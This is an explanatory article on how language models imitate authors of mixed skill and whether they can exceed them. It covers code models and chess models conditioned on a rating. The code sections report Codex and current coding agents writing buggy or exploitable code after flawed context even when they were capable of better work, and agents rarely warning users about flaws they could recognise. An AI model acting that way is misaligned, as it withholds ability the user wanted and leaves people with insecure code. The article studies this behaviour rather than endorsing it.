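# Conditioning language models on skill level, and whether imitation can exceed the best demonstrators

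## Imitating a mix of authors, and what beating the best of them means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers train it on a huge collection of writing by people of very different ability, including professional code and homework, and chess games by masters and beginners. Researchers call this kind of training imitation learning. A demonstrator is any person or program whose recorded behaviour is in the training data. Some papers say "expert" instead, even for weak chess players. The model learns to predict what its demonstrators did, and is not rewarded for performing well.

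Training on such a mix raises two questions. The first is whether the prompt, the text a user supplies, determines how skillfully the model performs. The second is whether the model can do better than everyone it learned from. These questions are distinct, although a request like "answer as a world-class expert" seems to raise both. A prompt could get the model to imitate the best author in the data without getting it to outperform that author.

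### Prediction as imitation of a mixture

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the network gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A separate procedure then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through this loop with small numbers.

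During training, the penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose a line of code is right in 77.5% of the training examples and buggy in the other 22.5%. A model that predicts exactly those shares has an average loss of 0.53, while a model that gives the right version a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.71. The second model writes better code, but it has a higher loss, which is the only measure training uses.

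Where do the frequencies come from? From many authors, each with their own habits, so a perfect imitator reproduces a weighted average of those authors:

p(y|x) = Σ_s p(s|x) · p(y|x,s)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible continuation and s is the author's skill. The term p(y|x,s) is the probability that an author of skill s continues x with y, and p(s|x) is the probability that the author of x has skill s. The whole sum is the mixture. The prompt appears in both terms, as the task in the first and as evidence about the author's skill in the second.

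Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use the same formula with a broader hidden variable that covers an author's emotions, beliefs and goals. On their account, generating text amounts to sampling a possible speaker who fits the context and then writing as that speaker. The match with human text is exact only in the ideal case where the data are representative and training has fully converged. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) had already applied this idea, using a mixture of simple sequence generators to explain how a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

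The training texts aren't labeled with s, so the model has to infer it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether a network makes this kind of inference in a toy world with three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 documents, each containing ten propositions by a single unnamed author. A simple classifier (a probe) could read the author's type from the network's internal activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for the first type made it write that type's propositions 89% of the time. The authors in this experiment differ in belief rather than ability, but the formula needs the same kind of inference. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent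 Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that a model trained only on the moves of human chess games also infers the players' ability.

### Careful and careless coders

Suppose a training set contains code from equal numbers of careful and careless programmers. Careful programmers put a bug in 5% of their samples, and careless programmers in 40%. Each sample has a bug or not independently of the others, and one person wrote everything in the prompt.

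If the prompt contains no evidence about its author, the imitator gives careful and careless coders equal weight, so its own error rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%. If the prompt contains three buggy samples, the weight on "careless" rises to 99.8% and the predicted error rate to about 40%, because a careful coder produces three bugs in a row with probability 0.05³, or about 0.0001, and a careless one with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. If it contains three clean samples, the probabilities are 0.95³ = 0.857 and 0.6³ = 0.216, so the weight on "careless" falls to 20% and the predicted error rate to about 12%.

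| Samples in the prompt | Weight on "careless" | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 22.5% |
| One buggy | 88.9% | 36.1% |
| Three buggy | 99.8% | 39.9% |
| One clean | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Three clean | 20.1% | 12.0% |
| Ten clean | 1.0% | 5.3% |

A bug is eight times as likely from a careless coder as from a careful one, while a clean sample is only about 1.6 times as likely from a careful coder as from a careless one. With these numbers, it takes five clean samples to outweigh one buggy sample, so it is much easier to lower the quality of the imitator's code with buggy examples than to raise it with clean ones. OpenAI's early code model Codex did write worse code after buggy examples.

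This way of steering a model, by changing its input while its weights stay fixed, is called conditioning. In skill conditioning, the input indicates how able the author is, either explicitly (a chess rating, a job title) or implicitly (earlier mistakes). Conditioning alone can only select within the range of skill in the data. The imitator's error rate always equals 5% plus 35% times the weight it puts on "careless", and that weight cannot fall below zero, so no prompt can bring the error rate below 5%. A header that credits the code to the greatest programmer alive does no better than proof that the author is careful, because the data contain nobody better to imitate.

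That holds for an imitator that follows the formula exactly. A real network only approximates the formula, and might continue a trend in skill beyond the most skilled examples in its training data. Experiments are needed to find out whether any network does this.

### Base models and assistants

The formula describes a model that has only learned to predict text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call this first phase of training "pre-training" and the resulting model a "base model". Most people only use assistants, which developers make by training base models further on example dialogues, human ratings or checked answers (post-training). Marks and colleagues argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant.

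Kang and colleagues tested how far post-training moves a model from the mixture by comparing seven open models before and after it, on five collections of conversation. If a model matches the distribution of human text, it should assign about the same probability to what people wrote as to its own output. The base models nearly did. The post-trained models assigned high probability to their own output and much lower probability to the human text. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training leaves the "personality" part of the hidden variable largely independent of the context. If that applies to skill as well, clumsy code in a prompt should lower the quality of an assistant's code less than it lowers a base model's. But they measured dialogue, and skill may behave differently.

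Some of the mixture remains after post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, in the open model OLMo-3 within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The vectors still largely worked for steering the model after post-training, though post-training had changed how strongly the traits showed. An experiment on a base model is therefore a loose guide to an assistant.

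### Elo ratings

Many of the cleanest experiments use chess, because chess has a good measure of skill. An Elo rating is a number that predicts results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, and 10 to that power is 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%. The official table of FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, also has 76% for a lead of 198 to 206 points.

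Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players in the same pool. FIDE describes the scale as arbitrary in its regulations. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, refers to an analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 in which results departed from the table. In March 2024 FIDE corrected the scale by compressing ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the upper part of that range, which raised a 1500 rating to 1700. A 1500 rating on Lichess, the free chess site whose games train most of the research models, does not indicate the same strength as a FIDE rating of 1500. Lichess uses a related system called Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

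A rating also differs from move-matching accuracy, which is how often a model's top choice is the move the human played. A model that predicts weak players' moves very accurately will itself play weakly.

### Temperature

Conditioning changes the probabilities by changing the prompt. Temperature changes them after the network has done its work. With temperature τ, each probability p_i becomes

p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

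so each is raised to the power 1/τ, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one again. (Programmers usually divide the logits by τ instead, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes is equivalent.) At τ = 1 nothing changes. Lower values shift weight to the likeliest options and higher values even the options out. As τ approaches zero all the weight goes to the top option, and always taking it is called greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at τ = 0 itself, so software that offers a "temperature 0" setting usually just switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding, as Hydari and Iqbal point out.

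In the coder example with no evidence in the prompt, we can treat each sample as a choice between one right version and one buggy version. The imitator gives them probabilities of 77.5% and 22.5%. At τ = 0.5, we square both probabilities to get 0.601 and 0.051, then rescale them to sum to 1, which gives the buggy version a probability of 7.8%. At τ = 0.25, its probability is 0.7%.

That is well below 5%, the limit for prompting alone. Low temperature works because it favours the most common version of each sample, which is always the right one, since even careless coders get each sample right more often than not. This is usually called denoising, which means removing errors that differ between demonstrators or between one demonstrator's attempts.

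Lowering the temperature can also amplify correlated errors, the mistakes that many demonstrators share. Suppose that 60% of programmers share one misconception and write the same wrong line. At τ = 0.5, the model writes that line 69% of the time, and greedy decoding produces it every time. Real decoding also works token by token instead of choosing between two finished samples, and the most likely next token may not lead to the most likely program.

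### Three ways to be better than the best

In the coder example, an imitator of mediocre programmers makes fewer mistakes than the best of them. "Better than the best demonstrator" can mean at least three things, and how impressive this result is depends on which one is meant.

The weakest is *better on average than any one person*. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this standard, defining transcendence as the model earning a higher average reward over a set of test inputs than every single demonstrator. Wide but patchy knowledge can be enough to meet it. Suppose a cryptographer and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's. Each scores 70% on a test split equally between the two fields. If each wrote 80% of the training text in their own field, a plain imitator at temperature 1 scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% and beats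 them both. If they had written equally about everything, it would score 70% and tie. This is consistent with a proof by Zhang and colleagues that plain imitation cannot beat the best demonstrator when all demonstrators have equal weight on every input.

A stricter standard is to be *better than the best available person on each item*. The 82% imitator doesn't meet it, because anyone who could call the right specialist for each item would get 90%. Plain imitation can never meet it, because its accuracy on any one item is an average of the authors' accuracies, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Sampling at low temperature can meet it, as in the toy example, where the careful coders are the best people available for every sample and their error rate is 5%, compared with 0.7% for low-temperature sampling.

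The strongest reading of "beating the best demonstrator" is being able to produce what no demonstrator could. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that denoising is not evidence of this, and they are clearly right about a single step, since a careful coder writes the same clean sample 95% of the time. The distinction is less clear over a long task. If a program needs 100 clean samples in a row and nobody goes back to fix anything, a careful coder succeeds 0.6% of the time and the imitator at τ = 0.25 succeeds about 49% of the time. I would still not count that as a new ability, and a coder who tested and revised their work would close much of the gap.

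A more convincing case would be a question that neither the cryptographer nor the lawyer can answer alone. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls success on such questions skill generalization. The input is unfamiliar to every demonstrator, and the model has to combine what different people know. This still recombines existing knowledge, and Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover what they call skill discovery.

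A chess rating is an average over games, so we cannot use it alone to distinguish these readings. A model rated above every player in its data satisfies the weakest one, but we can only determine whether it satisfies either of the others by examining its individual moves.

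## Code models that answer buggy code with more bugs

The careful and careless coders of the previous section are imaginary, but OpenAI ran a very similar test on a real model, Codex, in 2021. OpenAI made Codex by training GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Codex had only learned to predict the next token, so it was close to a plain imitator. The model is long obsolete, but few later experiments are as well designed to test whether bad code in the prompt makes a model write worse code.

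### The Codex experiment

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured coding ability with HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the model a function header and a description of what it should do, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem. With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model (12 billion parameters) solved 28.8% of the problems, and a version with 300 million parameters solved 13.2%.

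Chen and colleagues then took 30 of these problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each. One function should put the letters of each word in a sentence into alphabetical order, but one wrong variable name makes it sort the letters of the whole sentence for every word. Another should list the planets between two given planets, but it works only if the first planet is closer to the Sun.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 158 problems at temperature 0.2. Before each problem, they gave Codex three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. In some prompts they also added a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

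Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The added instruction helped only a little. Codex also fell short of its best when the prompt contained no solved problems. Chen and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples.

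The gap could grow with model size even if larger models are no more sensitive to bugs, because they solve more problems to begin with. If buggy examples reduced every model's correct solutions by a quarter, the gap would be 3.3 percentage points for a model that solves 13.2% of problems and 7.2 points for one that solves 28.8%.

The low temperature makes the basic result more convincing. At 0.2, a model nearly always picks its most likely tokens, so the extra bugs probably didn't come from random sampling alone. The buggy examples must have changed which code Codex gave the highest probability, or close to it.

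### The argument that Codex was misaligned

Chen and colleagues used this result to argue that Codex was misaligned, meaning roughly that it could do what the user wanted but did something else. They define a model as misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it is capable both of producing A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. They count a model as capable of something if a different prompt, or a small amount of further training, would bring out the ability.

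Codex wrote better code after correct examples, which is direct evidence that it could. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is much weaker. Chen and colleagues put an explicit instruction in the prompt and assumed that a little further training would teach the model to detect it. That is very likely true, since a fixed comment is easy to spot. But most users don't write such a comment, and the experiment did not test whether Codex could work out from an ordinary prompt that the user wants working code. If we grant that Codex had both abilities, the extra bugs it wrote after buggy examples complete the argument.

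This argument doesn't depend on skill conditioning. Codex would be misaligned in this sense whether it inferred that the author was careless or mechanically copied a bad pattern from the lines above. The experiment can therefore support the conclusion about misalignment without explaining why the code got worse.

Chen and colleagues explain this by describing Codex as continuing the prompt in a way that matches its training data. They predict that such a model will follow confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, no matter how well it can code. They also expect it to add some flaws after fairly good code. The mixture formula leads to the same predictions.

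McKenzie and colleagues interpret the Codex result similarly. Their paper on inverse scaling, where a model gets worse at a task as it gets better at predicting text, lists the result under "unwanted imitation". In the training data, buggy code is more likely than clean code to be followed by more buggy code, and the model imitates that pattern. The Codex result is not strictly inverse scaling, because only the relative score got worse.

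### Unfamiliar input and copied patterns

The argument that Codex was misaligned assumes it could have written good code after the buggy examples. That might be false if the examples were unlike anything in its training data, since models can perform badly on unfamiliar input. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose common types of bugs, such as loops that run one step too far and single-character typos. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and also describe the public code that models learn from as known to contain bugs.

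This reply is reasonable, but it does not rule out strangeness as the explanation. Individual bugs may be common while three wrong solutions in a row, each contradicting the description directly above it, are rare. One of the buggy solutions in Chen and colleagues' sample prompt even ends in an incomplete conditional, which is a syntax error in Python. A better control would be correct code to which the model assigns as low a probability as it does to the buggy code. If Codex did well after that code, strangeness could not explain why it does worse after buggy code.

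Copying is a more serious rival explanation, because language models are very good at continuing patterns. McKenzie and colleagues held a public contest to find tasks that larger models do worse on, and one winning task asked models for a sequence that alternates between two symbols but ends unexpectedly. Nearly all the larger models kept alternating. The only ones to score above zero were two versions of GPT-4 and a GPT-3 series that OpenAI had trained further on highly rated outputs. Similarly, three functions that use the wrong variable might make a fourth wrong variable more likely, even if the model isn't estimating anyone's skill. If larger models are better at picking up patterns, copying would also help explain why the gap grew with model size.

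Codex can't have been copying whole lines, since the buggy solutions were for other problems, but it could have copied a type of mistake. It might also have inferred something about the document rather than the author, because a series of functions that all don't match their descriptions looks a lot like a debugging exercise.

An experimenter could distinguish skill inference from copying by using only one kind of bug in the examples, such as loops that run too far, and then setting a problem that needs no loop but leaves room for other mistakes. A model that has inferred a careless author should make more mistakes of every kind, while the score of a model that is copying should barely change. Correct but clumsy examples would also help, since they suggest low skill without containing a bug to copy. The experimenter could also keep the bugs but add a comment attributing the buggy functions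 to a student and the next function to the teacher who corrected them. A model that tracks the author should then largely disregard the bugs.

### Bugs inside the function being completed

A later experiment produced a far larger drop. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, took correct HumanEval solutions, reversed one operator in each (changing a plus to a minus, for example), and cut the solution off somewhere after the change. The model had to complete the function from there. They tested CodeGen and InCoder models on 1,896 such cases, which they call buggy-HumanEval. The table gives the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests (pass@1).

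| Start of the function | CodeGen 350M | CodeGen 2B | InCoder 1B | InCoder 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.0% | 54.9% | 41.1% | 50.6% |
| One operator reversed | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Removed | 4.7% | 9.3% | 3.9% | 6.9% |

The models did worse when their starting code contained a single wrong operator than when they had no starting code. Dinh and colleagues saw the same pattern with real mistakes from programming competitions, where scores fell from 24.1–37.8% after a correct start to 1.2–4.3% after a buggy one.

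The drop is large, but it is weaker evidence of skill inference than the Codex result. In the Codex test the buggy functions are finished and separate, so a model can solve the new problem without touching them. In buggy-HumanEval the bug is part of the answer, and the model can add code after it but cannot delete it. In one problem, the function must report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and the altered code subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. The natural next step, checking whether the balance is negative, now gives the wrong answer. To succeed, the model has to detect the mistake and compensate by checking whether the balance is positive. A model that predicted what an excellent programmer would write could easily fail, because excellent programmers rarely have to write code like that.

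Dinh and colleagues also let a separate repair program edit the finished code, which raised scores on buggy-HumanEval to 22.5–25.2%, roughly half of what the models scored after a correct start. The repair program was especially good at fixing wrong operators, so the exact scores don't apply to other bugs. But much of the original drop clearly came from the models being unable to change the bad line.

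### Coding assistants and agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments mostly use real projects, and many of them study security flaws, which an attacker can exploit even in code that otherwise works. They show that current systems still reproduce bad code from their context.

In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied code that programmers have commented out so that it doesn't run. They took 1,000 Python files from GitHub, cut a defective passage out of each, and put it back as a comment near the gap. They had two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, fill the gap using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assistants reproduced the defects more often than when there was no comment or the comment contained unrelated code. Of the 1,000 defects, 340 were maintainability problems, so the result covers poor style as well as outright bugs.

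The assistants still reproduced defects when Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of the commented-out code, and labelling the code as vulnerable made little difference. Telling the assistants to ignore the commented-out code reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. This looks more like copying than skill inference. If anything, disabling faulty code and labelling it as vulnerable shows some care, so a model that tracked the programmer's skill should not have written worse code.

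A model can also reproduce a memorised bug when the prompt contains none. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code before lines that programmers had got wrong and later fixed. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. Experiments on public code therefore have to keep the task fixed and change only the surrounding code, or researchers may mistake memorised bugs for an effect of the prompt.

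Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, kept the task fixed. They built 145 tasks from known security flaws in real projects, removed the vulnerable code, had models write it again, and attacked the result with a working exploit. In 74 of the tasks, the project contained similar code with the same weakness. Adding one such example to the prompt raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even though the prompt also contained code showing the proper safeguard. Irrelevant code of the same length, in the same place, raised it by only 0.6 points, so the models were responding to the content of the example, not just to a longer or more cluttered prompt.

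The largest effects come from coding agents, models that can search a project, edit its files and run programs. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five of them: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3. The researchers removed a security-critical passage from real C and C++ projects and had the agents rewrite it. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one in which it was not. When the similar code was insecure, the agents' rate of secure solutions was 25 to 49 percentage points lower, with an average drop of 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%.

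Part of that drop may come from a reasonable inference about the program. If similar functions in a project all skip a safety check, an engineer might conclude that some other part of the code already performs it. This explanation mostly doesn't apply to a second test by Sun and colleagues, in which the agents had to write a new web application in a folder next to unrelated ones. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, insecure neighbours lowered the rate of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. The effect was far smaller than in the first test. The two tests also differ in other ways, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of how much the agents relied on the project for information.

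On average, bad neighbours didn't do more harm than good ones did good, contrary to what the coder example might lead us to expect. That example assumed that bugs are rare, which makes each one informative. When insecure code is common, a secure example is more informative about its author than an insecure one. Security flaws seem to be common in generated code. When Yu and colleagues showed models only the file they were editing, 44.3% of the programs worked but were exploitable, and 12.6% were secure.

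Sun and colleagues also tested whether the agents could recognize the flaws in their own code, which Chen and colleagues could only assume. They asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, and the agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time. So these agents usually had the relevant knowledge, or could retrieve it when asked, but did not apply it while writing. The agents rarely warned the user unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5 did so 5.9% of the time, and the other three never did.

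### Whether one kind of flaw leads to others

Sun and colleagues nearly ran the experiment that would separate skill inference from copying. In one version of the web application test, they chose neighbours whose security flaws could not occur in the new application. For example, a neighbour might mishandle file paths, while the new program never opens a file named by the user. They told the agents to follow the existing code style, which had strengthened the effect of neighbours in the earlier tests. The irrelevant flaws changed the security of the new code only slightly and inconsistently.

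They also made the neighbouring code insecure in one respect at a time. The agents then mainly produced more flaws of that type, while changes in the other types were small and inconsistent. If the agents had been matching the general skill of a careless author, flaws of every type should have increased. Copying therefore explains the pattern better than a general estimate of skill, at least in these agents.

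The test could have missed a small spillover from one kind of flaw to another, because the neighbours had only a modest effect. The insecure neighbours also passed all their functional tests, so they are weak evidence that a bad programmer wrote them. They look more like the work of a competent programmer with a blind spot, and a model that inferred exactly that blind spot would produce the same results as one that copied the flaw. The Codex prompts contained three solutions that don't work, which is a much stronger sign of general incompetence, but none of these studies repeated that test with unrelated types of bug.

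### What post-training has changed

None of these studies compares a base model with the assistant trained from it, so they can't show how much post-training has reduced the effect. Codex is also a poor baseline for today's agents, because Chen and colleagues tested whether short functions worked, while the recent studies test whether an attacker can exploit code in a large project.

Instructions seem to work better than they did on Codex. In the C and C++ projects, a general reminder to follow good security practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's secure rate from 42% to 68% when the similar code was insecure, and from 91% to 100% when it was secure. This shrank the gap by about a third, from 49 points to 32. Across all five agents, the gap was still between 11 and 32 points after either a security reminder or a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code. Post-training may explain some of the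 improvement, since it teaches models to follow instructions, but these agents are also far more capable than Codex in general.

In the web application test, warning agents about existing bugs, rather than telling them to follow the existing style, reduced both the harm from insecure code nearby and the benefit from secure code nearby. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code overall, without getting better at telling good code from bad.

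Post-training may have added a new reason to copy flaws. Developers generally want an assistant to follow their project's conventions, and when Sun and colleagues explicitly told the agents to do so, the gap in the C and C++ projects widened to between 39 and 55 points. When asked to explain their vulnerable code, the agents cited a similar flawed passage elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. These explanations are not reliable evidence of what caused the output, but they fit with an assistant that reproduces flaws because it is trying to be consistent, whereas a base model would reproduce them because it predicts what a careless author would write next.

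Running the original Codex test on a current base model and on the assistant trained from it would show how much each cause contributes. Chen and colleagues published their data, but HumanEval is probably too easy for today's models, so the test would need harder problems.

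## Chess models told which rating to play at

The code experiments don't show whether a model writes bugs because it has inferred a careless author or because it copies the bugs in its prompt. Chess researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a rating, since a number contains no bad moves to copy. Chess sites also record both players' ratings for every game, so the skill s in the mixture formula is a label in the training data and the model doesn't have to guess it. A good imitator should play like a beginner when given a rating of 1100 and like an expert when given 2500.

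### From nine networks to one

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues wanted a program that plays like a person of a chosen strength. The usual way to weaken a chess engine (a program built to win) is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. They tried this with Stockfish, the leading engine, but the weakened versions didn't play like weak humans. Every version matched the moves of 1900-rated players more often than those of 1100-rated players.

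Maia is a set of nine neural networks trained on human games from Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games in which both players belonged to the same 100-point rating band, from 1100 for the lowest network to 1900 for the highest. Across these bands, the networks' top choice matched the human's move 46% to 53% of the time, while no engine did better than 46%. Each network was most accurate for players at or slightly above the level it had learned from. For example, Maia 1100 did best on players in the 1200s, and Maia 1900 on players in the 1900s. Even so, these two networks chose the same move in 65% of positions, despite the 800-point gap between their training bands.

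Switching between nine networks isn't strictly conditioning, because each network has its own weights. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine with a single network that takes both players' rating categories as input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a study of Maia-2's internals, reports 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The network learns a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each category. Tang and colleagues preferred categories to a plain number because players' behaviour does not change in proportion to their rating.

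Using one network made the predictions much more consistent from one rating to the next. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and in 1% for the original Maia. They also changed only the ratings and kept the rest of the input fixed. Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's choice in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%, which is clean evidence of skill conditioning. But Maia-2 has a single category for everyone rated 2000 or above, which groups strong club players with world champions.

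### Blending a weak and a strong vector

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. (This Zhang is not the Zhang of *Transcendence*.) Their system, Allie, treats a chess game as a text whose tokens are moves. Its network has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. The researchers sampled these games so that each 100-point rating band contributed roughly the same number.

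Two vectors stand in front of the first move, one for each player's rating. If every possible rating had its own vector, each vector would have few games to learn from, and the network would have no way of knowing that 1500 and 1505 are almost the same. Allie therefore learns only two vectors, a weak one that stands for a rating of 500 and a strong one that stands for 3000. It represents any other rating k as a blend of the two:

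e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

For a rating of 1100, γ is 1900/2500 = 0.76, so the blend is 76% weak and 24% strong. For 2500, it is 20% weak and 80% strong. Similar ratings get nearly identical vectors, so games at one rating also help the network learn about ratings close to it. The blend changes linearly with rating, but Allie's play doesn't have to, because the rest of the network can respond more sharply to changes in some parts of the rating range than in others.

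*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of blend in Maia-3, with endpoints of 0 and 5000. A rating of 1100 is 78% weak, and a rating of 2500 is half weak and half strong. The strong endpoint is far above any human rating, so training never uses the strong vector on its own. Maia-3 takes in the previous seven positions as well as the current one, and its largest version has 79 million parameters.

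Monroe and colleagues compared all these systems on the same 884,049 positions from human blitz games. For the original Maia, they used whichever of its nine networks was closest to the player's rating.

| System | How the rating enters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Choice of nine networks, 1100 to 1900 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | One vector for each of 11 categories | 52.0% |
| Allie without search | Blend of vectors for 500 and 3000 | 55.7% |
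| Allie with search | The same blend | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Blend of vectors for 0 and 5000 | 57.1% |

The table doesn't show which way of encoding the rating is best, because the systems also differ in training data and network design. Maia-2, for example, learned from slower games and takes only the current position as input. Maia-3's lead over Allie without search is largest for very strong players, at up to 5 percentage points.

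### Allie's games against people

Move-matching accuracy measures how well a model predicts human moves, but measuring its playing strength requires games against opponents. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues put Allie and Maia on Lichess for several weeks, and they played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people.

Four versions of Allie played. The basic version received its opponent's rating as its own and sampled its moves at temperature 1, so it was meant to be an even match for everyone. A greedy version always received a rating of 2500 and played its most likely move. The other two versions added search to the basic one. Maia used the network whose rating was closest to the opponent's.

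The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations before choosing a move. It uses Allie's predictions of human moves to select which continuations to explore, and a second output of the network, which predicts who will win, to evaluate the resulting positions. One version explored 50 continuations for every move. The adaptive version made the number proportional to the time a person would spend on the move, as predicted by a third output. At 10 continuations per predicted second, for example, it would explore 10 for a one-second move and 120 for a twelve-second move. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues set the actual rate so that the average was again 50. All three outputs were trained only on human games, so the search uses no knowledge from a stronger engine.

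They converted results into ratings using FIDE's method, in which a system's performance rating is the average rating of its opponents plus an amount that depends on its score. A score of 50% adds nothing, and 75% adds 193 points. They then grouped opponents into 200-point bands and calculated the skill calibration error for each band, the absolute difference between the system's performance rating and its opponents' average rating. A system that is an even match for everyone in a band has an error of zero.

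| System | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players | Mean calibration error | Largest calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 1251 | 2138 | 146 | 336 |
| Allie, temperature 1 | 1134 | 2136 | 127 | 351 |
| Allie, greedy, set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 | 677 |
| Allie, fixed search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 | 166 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 | 95 |

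The rating input worked very well at the bottom of the scale, where Allie without search performed at 1134 against 1100-rated players, but it failed at the top, where Allie performed at 2136 against 2500-rated players and scored only 11.1% against opponents above 2400. Greedy play raised its performance to 2260, still 240 points below the rating in its input, and only adaptive search closed the gap.

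Zhang, Jacob and colleagues describe Maia and Allie without search as roughly evenly matched with players below 2100. That summary is fair but loose. If the study's eight or so rating bands count equally, a mean error of 127 points and a largest error of 351 imply an average error of about 95 points in the other bands. A 95-point advantage means scoring 63% instead of 50%. So these models play at roughly the rating they are told to below about 2100, but clearly do not near 2500 unless the program also searches.

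The greedy version's calibration errors mean little, because it wasn't meant to match its opponents' strength. Its performance rating was 1799 against 1100-rated players and 2260 against 2500-rated ones. A rating should describe the same strength against anyone, but performance ratings are unreliable when one side wins nearly every game. By the Elo formula, a 1799 player should score 98.2% against 1100-rated opponents and a 2260 player 99.9%, so two extra losses in a hundred games can account for the difference.

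The smaller numbers are also imprecise because of chance. If the 7,483 games were spread evenly over five systems and eight rating bands, each system would have fewer than 200 games per band. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a newer chess model, gives the 95% margin of error for 200 games as about 50 rating points in either direction. Even a perfectly calibrated system would therefore have a mean error of around 20 points, and adaptive Allie's 49 is not far above that. The difference between 2136 and 2528 is much too large to be due to chance.

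Maia overshot at the lowest rating level, performing at 1251 against 1100-rated players. Lichess has listed the bot that runs Maia 1100 with a blitz rating of 1446. The number in a Maia network's name describes the players it learned from, and its own strength can differ considerably from theirs. Denoising is probably part of the reason, since Maia always picks the most likely move. Allie sampled its moves at temperature 1 and came much closer to 1100.

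### Better predictions do not always mean stronger play

In this study, move-matching accuracy was a poor guide to playing strength. Allie without search matched human moves 4.1 percentage points more often than Maia, yet the two performed within 2 rating points of each other against 2500-rated players. Adding adaptive search raised Allie's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and its performance by nearly 400 rating points.

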